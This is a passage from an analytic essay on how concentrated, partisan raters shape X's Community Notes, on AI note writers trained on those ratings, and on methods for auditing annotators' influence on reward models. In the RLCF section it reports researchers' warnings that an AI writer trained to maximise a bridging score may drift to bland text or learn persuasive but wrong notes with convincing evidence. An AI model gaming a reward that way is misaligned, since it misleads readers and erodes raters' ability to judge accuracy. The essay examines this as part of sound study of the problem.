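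Chuai and colleagues also looked at whose ratings made notes disappear. Once X displayed a note, it received many more ratings. People whose past ratings resembled the writer's became more supportive, and people whose past ratings opposed the writer's became more negative. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposing raters, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose. Removing mostly negative ratings tends to raise a score, so this result is partly arithmetic, and some of the opposing raters may have spotted real mistakes. Notes about health or politics and notes on posts by influential users were especially likely to disappear.

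### Whether the busiest raters are more partisan

The busiest raters' large share of the ratings would matter less if they had the same mix of views as everyone else. Nudo and colleagues estimated raters' political leanings from 18.2 million ratings of notes. The notes were on posts by accounts that earlier research had labelled Republican or Democratic. The researchers counted approval of a note that calls a post misleading as a vote against the post author's party, and rejection as a vote for it. They reversed the rule for notes that defend a post.

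A rater's leaning is the number of their votes that help Republicans or hurt Democrats, minus the number that do the opposite, divided by the total of both. A rater with 30 votes of the first kind and 10 of the second scores 0.5 on a scale from −1 (every vote favors Democrats) to 1 (every vote favors Republicans).

Among people with at least 30 such ratings, the average was −0.08, close to an even balance. The researchers sorted raters into ten groups by activity and measured how clearly each group split into two camps. On the statistic they used, a value above 2 indicates separate peaks. It was about 2.8 in the least active groups and 4.2 in the most active one, whose members also leaned more Republican. Estimates for people with few ratings are noisier, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

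The measure doesn't separate which posts people choose to rate from how fairly they rate them. A person who looks only at Democrats' posts and approves only accurate corrections gets a score of 1, just like a Republican who approves every attack on a Democrat. Busy raters concentrate on particular authors. In a model fitted to the data, the number of different authors a rater engages with levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. Some of the apparent partisanship may therefore come from raters choosing a narrow set of authors. That choice can also skew the outcome if notes on other people's posts wait longer for ratings.

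Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern without using party labels. In their model, raters formed two distinct political camps only when the researchers left out people with fewer than 50 ratings. Part of this effect comes from the model itself, which places people with few ratings near the center.

### What bridging protects against

X's best defense is that one side can't get a note displayed just by rating a lot. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at X and researchers at Stanford, reports that about 60% of all ratings up to January 2025 were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had Helpful status.

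Bridging is less effective at stopping people from blocking a note. In the simplified version of the model, a note that everyone in one camp likes needs 80% approval in the other camp to reach a score of 0.4. Suppose 80% of the second camp's ordinary members approve, but busy partisans who reject the note supply a quarter of the camp's ratings. Approval in the camp falls to 60%, the score drops to 0.3, and the note stays hidden. The full model reduces this effect by placing the partisans further out on the scale, where it predicts that they will reject the note, so their rejections lower the score less.

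Bridging also works only for disagreements that the model can represent. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. X's basic model has a single scale, so it cannot represent this division separately. If a note about vaccines divides people by trust but not by party, its score depends roughly on its average approval. X would display the note at 90% approval but not at 50%, so the result depends on which side submits more ratings.

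Lopsided turnout may not matter much on average, since adding a second scale barely changed the scores of notes with lopsided turnout. But X seldom displays these notes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right division, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 71.5% of the fifth that divided people least on the second scale and only 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Some of the notes X didn't display may have been less helpful anyway.

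A group that coordinates its ratings can do more damage than partisans acting separately. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published algorithm on ratings by 10,750 simulated people. A coordinated minority could hide at least 90% of the helpful notes it targeted while leaving other notes largely unaffected. The minority had to make up between 5% and about 20% of all raters, depending on how polarized the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. X's filter for low-scoring raters worked while the group was small but failed once the group was large enough to shift the consensus.

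The simulated raters behaved as the algorithm assumes raters do, so real raters may be easier or harder to overwhelm. Five percent of the real raters would be more than 50,000 people, who would be difficult to organize. A smaller group of very active raters could supply the same share of ratings, though Truong and colleagues did not test that.

Users appear to have coordinated to remove notes at least once outside simulations. Indicator found that a group did this to notes on Conservative Party accounts during the 2024 UK election. An unusually large share of notes disappeared from 84 posts by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others linked to the party. Indicator thinks this may be the first documented case of its kind, but it is unclear who organized it.

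Besides bridging, X's protections include checks for groups that rate together and a waiting period in which provisionally qualified notes gather more ratings. Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated raters could still cause the core algorithm to score some weaker notes as widely supported, and they report that X has since deployed further measures against this.

The notes that X displays have done well in accuracy checks. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. Evidently, a small and politically lopsided group of active raters can still pick out accurate notes, at least on a subject with plenty of good sources.

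Such checks can't detect accurate notes that never appear. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election stayed hidden. If a busy minority blocked every accurate correction of its own side's posts, the notes X displayed could be just as accurate as before.

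## AI note writers trained on Community Notes ratings

At first, Community Notes ratings only determined which notes X displayed. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, and it has trained its own system on past ratings of how helpful people found notes. The people who rate most can therefore influence both which notes appear and what later notes are like.

### Using the bridging score as a reward

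Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed such an arrangement a few months before it began. Three of the nine worked on Community Notes at X. Under their plan, people and language models would both write notes, only people would rate them, and the ratings would help train the models. They call this training reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It would work as follows:

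1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of rater would judge a note.
2. Use the predicted ratings of a new draft to compute its bridging score, i_n.
3. Adjust the language model to make drafts with high scores more likely.

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the first two steps, a simulated jury in which a model predicts each rater's verdict from the note's text and the rater's profile. The researchers used the jury's score to choose among finished drafts, whereas RLCF would use such a score to train the AI note writer.

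The bridging score can reverse an ordinary reward model's ranking of two drafts. Suppose 90 of 100 raters are in one camp and 10 in the other. The first draft would get 95% approval in the large camp and 30% in the small one, and the second would get 85% in both. A reward based on average approval across all raters favors the first draft, with 88.5% against 85%. In the simplified version of X's model, where i_n is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.5, the second draft scores higher, with 0.35 against 0.125.

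This protects the smaller camp only if the reward model predicts its members well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* found that models of individual annotators were least accurate for those who often dissented. If the simulated members of the smaller camp resemble everyone else too closely, a draft can get a high reward without appealing to the real members.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize the score would learn to write in a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. A pointed correction with 95% approval in one camp and 65% in the other would score 0.30, while a vague one with 90% in both would score 0.40. They suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or approaches. That might keep notes varied, but raters could end up having to read many failed experiments.

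Li and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, and to assemble convincing evidence for them. Medical professionals found COVID-19 notes accurate, but they checked notes written before X admitted AI writers. Training an AI writer to raise its score could weaken the link between approval and accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest having AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters spot errors, though the raters would still have to judge which argument was right.

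They also worry that volunteers may stop writing notes if machines write most of them, and that too many notes could exhaust the volunteers who rate them.

### What the Community Writer learned from

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes X's own AI system, the Community Writer, as it ran in June 2026. The system uses human judgments at almost every stage.

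| Part | What it does | Human judgments it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Picks posts likely to get a Helpful note | Which earlier posts got one |
| CN Grok | Researches and writes drafts | What people found helpful in the past |
| ClaimOpinion | Picks the best of up to three drafts | Raters' reasons and notes' final statuses |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Drops drafts unlikely to become Helpful | Community Notes data, not specified further |
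| Recent Context Rejector | Drops drafts that repeat recent mistakes | The system's latest 100 Helpful notes and 100 failures |
| Deletion Model | Withdraws published notes likely to fail | Early ratings and final statuses of past notes |

CN Grok is a version of Grok, X's in-house language model, with further training on Community Notes data. According to Miller and colleagues, this training used information about what people had found helpful and was meant to improve the model's research, judgment and presentation. They don't specify which ratings they used, whether the bridging score was the reward, or whether they excluded raters below X's cutoff. CN Grok therefore learned from raters' judgments, but it may not be an example of RLCF as Li and colleagues proposed it.

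X's filter does affect the parts that learn from a note's final status, since low-scoring raters don't count towards that status. The Notable Post Model therefore learns mainly from the judgments of raters who passed the filter. The Deletion Model learned to predict final statuses, but it bases its predictions on live counts of ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints. Miller and colleagues don't mention removing low-scoring raters from those counts. If X leaves them in, people whose ratings couldn't help get a note displayed could still help get it deleted.

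The Deletion Model can withdraw a note after only three or four ratings if its confidence is high enough, even though a note needs ten to reach Helpful status. Contributors then stop seeing the note, so later raters can't restore it. This gives the earliest raters extra influence that counting each person's ratings would not reveal.

Models also reject far more drafts than people do. Over four weeks, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 notes, of which about 3,600 reached Helpful status. Its automatic checks stopped five-sixths of the drafts before any contributor saw them. Some of these checks concern sources, but others predict what raters would decide.

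Such predictions can be wrong. In the largest pool of posts, the Notable Post Model filtered out about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes. The model also uses the ratings of earlier notes on the same author's posts, so past ratings affect whose posts the system examines next.

### How AI writers earn their quota

Anyone can connect an AI writer to Community Notes through a public interface, but the writer must pass a test on 50 notes before contributors rate its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. ClaimOpinion, a model of earlier raters, then compares the notes with past Helpful ones.

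Of 65 accounts that started the test, 32 published notes, and 19 of those were still active. Only five failed ClaimOpinion's check. Most of the others either never submitted 50 notes or passed but published nothing.

After the test, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by its total number of notes. A writer with 13 Helpful and 3 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows 500. The last column shows the daily surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful notes if a writer uses its whole quota and keeps the same hit rate.

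| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last two weeks, and uses the higher figure. The two-week figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers don't lose quota because few people saw a post. A quota can't exceed five times a writer's recent daily average, and it drops to two notes a day if at least eight of the last ten decided notes were Not Helpful.

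These rules protect raters from too many poor notes, but they concentrate output. If nine writers have a hit rate of 10% and one has 20%, and all use their full quotas, the best one writes 53% of the notes, and the effective number of writers is 3.3. Human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful on notes with enough ratings to count, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be allowed about five notes a day, though people have different limits.

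AI writers with a good record also get more posts to choose from, and get them sooner. New writers see about 430 posts a day, each of which several users have asked X to check. Successful writers can choose from about 24,000, with a median age of about three hours instead of ten. They can also see ratings as they arrive, which the Deletion Model requires. X also scores the people who request notes, based on how their earlier requests turned out.

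The hit rate discourages AI writers from addressing disputed topics. A note that draws 50 ratings but splits the two camps stays undecided and lowers the writer's rate. A developer who tried to correct election rumors would lose quota, even if every correction was accurate.

### More than half of displayed notes

AI writers' share of displayed notes grew quickly. An early Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to Indicator.

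From June 2 to 29, 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using 22% of all ratings. It got nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. Some of that efficiency comes from choosing posts on which people are likely to agree and from deleting weak notes before they use up more ratings, neither of which requires better writing.

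Independent data from before most of this growth also favor AI writers. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that period X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, and AI writers needed 304 ratings per displayed note, compared with 908 for human writers. The gap in display rates was wider on political subjects, at 15.8% for AI notes and 5.7% for human ones. AI writers may have picked easier political posts, but their success clearly wasn't limited to trivial subjects.

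The most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some AI notes, for example, accurately corrected a joke. Raters cited bias or opinion less often for AI notes than for human notes, as one would expect if the AI writers were learning an inoffensive style. But success rates based on these ratings can't be used to detect persuasive errors, because an error that convinces raters counts as a success.

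AI notes may also make it easier to earn a good rater score. In R Street Institute's data, 88.8% of the AI notes that reached a verdict were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Someone who approved every AI note would therefore match about 89% of the verdicts, well above X's cutoff of 0.66. Deletion could add to the problem because ratings of undecided notes don't count towards a person's score. Unless X makes an exception, people who spot a bad note early get no credit when the system withdraws it.

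Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. The number of notes from all writers that became Helpful each day rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer arrived. But DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an item written with Indicator's staff, found that X's accounts wrote 55% of Helpful notes in September 2026. Everyone else wrote the other 45% of a total that was 1.86 times the old one, or about 84% of the earlier number, so displayed notes by people had fallen by at least 16%.

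AI writers may not have caused that fall, since people were already writing fewer notes in 2025. R Street found that human output stayed roughly stable through March 2026, when AI writers were still producing a small share of notes. The fall does mean that all the extra notes came from AI writers.

### The platform as the largest writer

Until autumn 2026, outsiders didn't know who ran most of these accounts. Indicator had credited the AI notes to hobbyists and researchers, and R Street had argued against state AI regulation partly because it would burden small independent developers. Miller and colleagues' work and X's published code then showed that X itself ran the most productive accounts. DiResta and Indicator counted six of these, which wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

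Counting accounts instead of operators would hide much of this concentration. If the six accounts shared their 55% of Helpful notes equally and countless other people wrote the rest, the effective number of writers would be close to 20. If X is counted as one writer, that number can't exceed 3.3.

X's main defense is that people still decide what appears. The Community Writer submits notes through the same public interface as outsiders, with the same entry test, quotas per account and raters. X has also released its code. When Indicator asked about the growth of AI notes in May, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that people "clearly value" them.

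Miller and colleagues also report that 42% of posts with Helpful notes had no note proposed by a person. They take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others people may not have noticed the claim, or the AI may have written its note before anyone else could. Contributors endorsed the AI notes by rating them, and the lack of a human note should not be counted as a second endorsement.

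DiResta and Indicator accept that human approval remains a real check, but they object that equal rules don't give outsiders an equal chance. X runs its own models on its own computers, and posts on X are among the most useful sources for notes. At the Community Writer's success rate, a developer needs about 66 drafts to get one note displayed, and an outsider has to pay for the research behind all of them.

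DiResta describes these obstacles from experience in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Her AI writer looks for election rumors, and she approves each note before submitting it. Many state and local government sites block automated visitors. Officials sometimes explain an incident on X, but her system can't read those posts unless she pays for access or for Grok. The Community Writer's models can search X and retrieve posts, profiles and video.

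The number of notes X's AI writers submit is also a simpler explanation for their scale than quality. DiResta and Indicator put the writers' success rate at about 9%, counting deleted notes, which is similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some prolific people. Each account may submit at most 500 notes a day, so the Community Writer needed at least three accounts to average more than 1,400 a day in June. Miller and colleagues say it uses several so that X can test new features while keeping a reliable main system. They don't suggest that outsiders can't do the same, but few could afford to.

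CN Grok may also have an advantage in training. Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote that X prohibits developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model. They don't say whether an outsider could give a large model the kind of further training that CN Grok received.

Human raters also have only limited control over what gets corrected, because they can reject notes but can't approve one that nobody wrote. X designs the scoring algorithm, sets the quotas, supplies the posts and runs the largest AI writer, so a blind spot in its system could leave whole subjects to human writers, whose share of notes is shrinking. People can still write notes on any post, and 30% of posts with Helpful notes had no AI note. Outsiders could test for blind spots by comparing the posts X's AI writers skip with those on which people later write Helpful notes.

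None of this would help notes that fail because raters are divided. DiResta recalls false claims that officials had rigged a ballot count in Los Angeles. People and AI systems both proposed corrections, but X displayed none of them. Cheaper access would let outsiders write more such notes, but it would not make the two camps more likely to agree.

### Citations as community feedback

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use the name RLCF for a method with no bridging score. They treat citations as a scientific community's verdict, and they document the training much more fully than X documents CN Grok's:

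1. Pair papers from the same field and period, and label the one with many more citations as better. This produced 720,341 pairs.
2. Train a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.
3. Have another model, Scientific Thinker, propose several research ideas, and let the judge compare each idea with all the others.
4. Use each idea's share of wins as its reward.

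Training raised the larger judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting an answer as correct only if the judge gave it with the papers in both orders. The judge also got better at predicting which of two papers conference reviewers had scored higher, so it had learned more than how to guess citation counts. Its gains persisted when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution, which makes fame a less likely explanation.

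Citation training accounts for less of the improvement in the ideas themselves. A panel of three language models chose the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was already 73.0% when the reward model was a judge with no citation training. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so these figures show how often other models rated the ideas as more promising.

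Citations have no equivalent of X's rater cutoff, but only people who publish can add them, and a prolific author who cites the same work in ten papers adds ten citations. A work that one large school of thought cites 100 times also ranks above one that many rival schools cite 60 times in total. Matching papers by field and date doesn't correct for this. To reward agreement across divides, as Community Notes tries to do, a developer would have to give more credit for citations from groups that rarely cite the same work.

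## Measuring influence over a model

An annotator's share of the judgments, or of the weight, can be a poor guide to how much they change the result. Suppose three annotators have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and an answer needs 51 votes to win. Any two annotators can win together, but none can win alone, so the one with 2 votes has as much power as either of the others.

### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. A voter gets one mark for each winning combination of voters that would lose if they left, and their index is their share of all the marks. In the example, the winning combinations are the three pairs and the full group. Each pair needs both its members, but the full group still wins if any one person leaves. That makes six marks, two for each voter, so everyone has an index of 1/3.

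The index can also show that someone has no power. The lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to criticize the county board in Nassau County, New York. As he described the system, its members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and 16 were enough to win. Any two of the top three members had a majority, so the other three could never change a result, even though they held a sixth of the votes.

Annotators with different reliability weights can have equal power. Three annotators with weights of 44%, 28% and 28% have the same power index, because any two of them can outvote the third.

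The index treats every vote as an independent coin toss. If the two people with 49 votes always agree, the third never decides anything, despite an index of 1/3. An auditor who has the actual votes can instead count, for each person, how many results would have changed if that person had voted the other way. Neither measure helps much with the many preference datasets that have one annotator per comparison. That annotator decides the label, but the label's effect on the model depends on the rest of the training.

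### Counting independent opinions

People who make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. If n people's judgments vary equally and any two of them correlate at ρ, the group carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the group's average. A thousand raters whose judgments correlate at 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. Hiring more would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

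Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 cases, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 cases, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Weighting the judges did not make up for this. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the answers right, while a simple majority got 72.0%.

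Human annotators did better. Across three datasets, Kohli estimated that ten of them were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators. This implies correlations between annotators of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. At those levels, however many annotators a developer hires, they are equivalent to at most about 6 to 12 independent ones. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it can't detect groups who tend to make the same mistakes.

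The formula measures information about a right answer. On a question of values, counting a thousand people who agree as only ten would penalize a community for having a shared view. The adjusted number therefore suits annotators who supply evidence, in Coyne's terms, much better than annotators who represent the public.

### Retraining without someone

To find out what a person's judgments do to the model, an auditor can train it with and without them and compare the results:

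influence = B(all the data) − B(the data without that person),

where B is any behavior the auditor can measure, such as how often a reward model prefers the more cautious of two answers about drugs.

Measured influence depends heavily on the choice of B. Using a small image classifier, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even exact calculations rank training examples differently depending on which behavior is measured and whether the examples are removed or reweighted. An annotator may strongly influence how a model handles jokes but hardly affect how it handles medicine.

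Measuring influence by retraining takes many runs because two runs on the same data also differ by chance, so each version of the model has to be trained several times. For the 227 annotators in MultiPref, training five times without each annotator and five times with everyone included would take 1,140 runs. Removing annotators one at a time also misses influence that they share. If twenty annotators hold the same unusual view, removing all of them may change the model even when removing any one does not. Auditors therefore need to test groups as well.

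In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on different groups' ratings. The 1,095 raters, from the US and Germany, had judged answers to gender-related prompts. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points.

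How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, training on the majority's verdict lowered it by 15.8, and training only on unanimous verdicts lowered it by 3.9. The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority's verdict is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples, but averaging the ratings, which leaves one per answer, lowered toxicity nearly as much, by 22.9 points. A language model scored the results, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

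These experiments replaced one group's ratings entirely with another's, so a modest change in the mix of annotators would probably have had a smaller effect. Training a model for a group also doesn't always bring its answers closer to that group's. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' answers with survey data before and after fine-tuning for German culture. The match improved in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons across demographic groups and got worse in 49.7%. Fine-tuning for Mexican culture gave similar results.

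### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. If comparison i gets slightly more weight in training, behavior B changes at a rate of roughly

−g_B · H⁻¹ · g_i.

Here g_i describes how the model's error on that comparison changes as each parameter changes, and g_B describes how the behavior changes. H describes how sharply the total training error curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits changes to the parameters. Adding up the results for all of one person's comparisons gives an estimate of that person's influence.

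H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) also compressed the data stored for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing their influence then took 92 seconds. An earlier method needed 28.8 hours.

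They used the method to look for annotators' bias towards long answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data. For B, they used the reward model's error on a test set in which the better answer was also short. Human reviewers then checked the 100 comparisons that the method ranked as most harmful and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. But the reviewers judged 38 of the flagged labels correct, so a bad score is enough reason to recheck a label but not to delete it.

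In a related test with artificially flipped labels, 50 test examples were enough. This makes it easy to aim the method at a particular problem, but it gives a lot of power to whoever picks the examples. As with gold questions, annotators whose taste doesn't match the chosen examples will look harmful.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the error, which is rarely true of neural networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared influence scores with the results of training small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. The study covers pre-training text, and preference data may behave differently.

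Chance variation between runs is a problem here too. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) presents an influence measure that accounts for this variation within a single training run. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the measure reliably detected planted examples that steered the model's opinions.

### Shapley values

Suppose a model scores 10 for politeness if its training data include labels from either of two annotators, and 0 if they include neither's. Retraining without one annotator at a time would leave the score at 10, which would suggest that neither has any influence. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what an annotator adds to the score over every order in which the annotators could join. Each annotator joins first in half the orders, adding 10, and second in the other half, adding nothing, so each gets 5.

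In general, annotator i's value is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that excludes i, |S| is the number of people in it, and v is the score of a model trained on that group's data. The values add up to the whole change that the preference data made.

Calculating each source's Shapley value exactly requires a training run for every possible group of sources, which is 511 runs for nine sources of data. For MultiPref's 227 annotators, the number of runs has 69 digits. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the 511 runs to nine by training one model on each source and recording how much the training changed the log-probability of a fixed set of answers. Adding up these changes predicts how a model trained on several sources in turn would score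 the same answers.

The prediction is exact only for ideal training. In tests on four models, its error was at most twice the variation between repeated runs. But the nine sources were collections of prompts, and dividing the data by person would be harder. The average MultiPref annotator made about 184 judgments, and a model trained on so few may barely differ from its starting point. Developers also usually shuffle their data instead of training on one source after another. Even the nine sources' values varied with the reward model used to score the results.

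| Method | Training runs for 227 annotators | Main known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each person | 228, before any repeats | Chance variation; misses people who can replace one another |
| Influence functions | None beyond the original | Approximation; depends on the test examples |
| Exact Shapley values | About 2 × 10⁶⁸ | Chance variation; depends on how the model is scored |
| Shapley values from separate models | 227 short runs | Assumes that effects add up; too little data per person |

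### Comparing a reward model with survey answers

An auditor who has a reward model but no information about its annotators can still ask whose opinions it resembles. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models:

1. Give the reward model a survey question and record its score r for each possible answer.
2. Turn the scores into percentages by dividing exp(r) for each answer by the total for all the answers.
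3. Measure the distance between these percentages and a group's actual answers, and divide it by the largest possible distance.
4. Subtract the result from 1 and average over all the questions. A perfect match scores 1.

When the answers have an order, such as "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", the distance is the average number of steps the reward model's answers would have to move to match the group's. Suppose the reward model gives the three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group's shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The average move is 0.6 steps out of a possible 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

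Elle used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The reward models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. On PRISM, the choice of reward model affected the score more than the choice of group. Alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring it closer to that group.

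The audit takes little compute because it needs no training, but its scores are easy to misread. In the three-answer example, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would have an alignment of 0.85, higher than the 0.7 of the model that scored them differently. Groups whose members are evenly divided will also look well represented by any model with weak preferences, which may explain part of the agreement between the rankings. An auditor should therefore include the score of a model that rates all answers equally for comparison. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the rankings may not hold for current models.

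A match also doesn't show where an opinion came from. A reward model could resemble Southerners without a single Southerner among its annotators.

### How much annotators matter

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

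The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. The Gemma version's top-ranked answers were variants of "Love", while the Llama version's were variants of "Freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training.

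They then trained their own reward models on both bases with the same data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Across datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and the two bases came close together at about 100,000. The choice of dataset made little difference.

Preference data therefore does change a reward model's values, but overcoming the base model's influence can take a lot of it. MultiPref is smaller than the smallest dataset in the experiment, and the first part of Anthropic's early data also has fewer than 100,000 comparisons. Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another team's two reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons,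 although that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

The experiments covered one-word answers and small models, and the researchers note that preference training works well for style, tone and avoiding harmful content. Annotators may have much more influence over whether a model refuses a dangerous request than over whether it prefers freedom over love. Where the base model has more influence than annotators, the people who shaped its training text, including Wikipedia editors and Reddit voters, still have influence.

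An auditor has to compare the same behavior before and after preference training, because a skewed reward model alone is not enough evidence of skewed annotators.

### A procedure for an auditor

An auditor with a company's full cooperation could combine these tests as follows:

1. Write down what the judgments are for and which behaviors to measure, before looking at any results. Include contested questions for which survey answers exist.
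2. Count each person's judgments and total weight, and calculate the Gini coefficient and effective number. Count people who write guidelines, gold answers or rubrics separately.
3. Where several people judged the same item, count the results that each person's vote decided, and estimate how strongly people's judgments correlate within and between groups.
4. Measure the chosen behaviors in a reward model built from the base model with little or no preference training. Then train several reward models on all the data to see how much they vary by chance.
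5. Use influence functions to find the people and groups who seem to matter most.
6. Retrain without them. For comparison, retrain after removing the same number of judgments by other people, on similar items.
7. If the company kept the work it rejected, retrain with that work restored.
8. Compare all the versions with survey answers from different groups.

The removal experiment on Community Notes lacked the control that step 6 provides. Suppose five reward models trained on all the data have alignments of 0.80 to 0.82 with some group. Removing the 20 busiest annotators' work lowers the alignment to 0.74, while removing the same amount of other people's work leaves it at 0.80. The auditor can then attribute the 0.06 difference to whose judgments were removed rather than to the loss of data.

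Measuring influence requires records that companies often don't publish and may not keep. Each judgment needs an annotator identifier that stays the same across batches and suppliers but doesn't reveal the person's name. The records should also include the weights, any labels that reviewers changed, the work of people whom the company rejected or dismissed, and information about annotators' groups. Without the work of the people who were excluded, an audit can measure concentration among the annotators who remain but not what the selection removed.

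Such records put annotators' privacy at risk. A persistent identifier links everything a person has said about politics, religion or sex, and group data can make it possible to identify them. Two countries, two genders, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three political positions make 240 combinations. A study with 1,095 participants would have fewer than five people per combination on average, and some participants would be the only one with theirs. Elle used only datasets whose participants had given informed consent and appeared under pseudonyms, but a pseudonym offers little protection to someone with a rare combination of traits.

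Collecting less information has a drawback too, since an auditor can't link an anonymous survey, like the one of Anthropic's red-teaming workers, to anyone's judgments. A compromise is to keep group data in a separate file, let the auditor use the company's own computers to link it to the judgments, and publish only totals for groups above a minimum size.

Among public datasets, MultiPref comes closest to permitting the whole procedure. It includes annotator identifiers, as Cao and colleagues note, and has several judgments per pair. PRISM has more information about its participants' backgrounds, so it suits comparisons between groups. OpenAssistant also includes identifiers but has little information about its volunteers' backgrounds.

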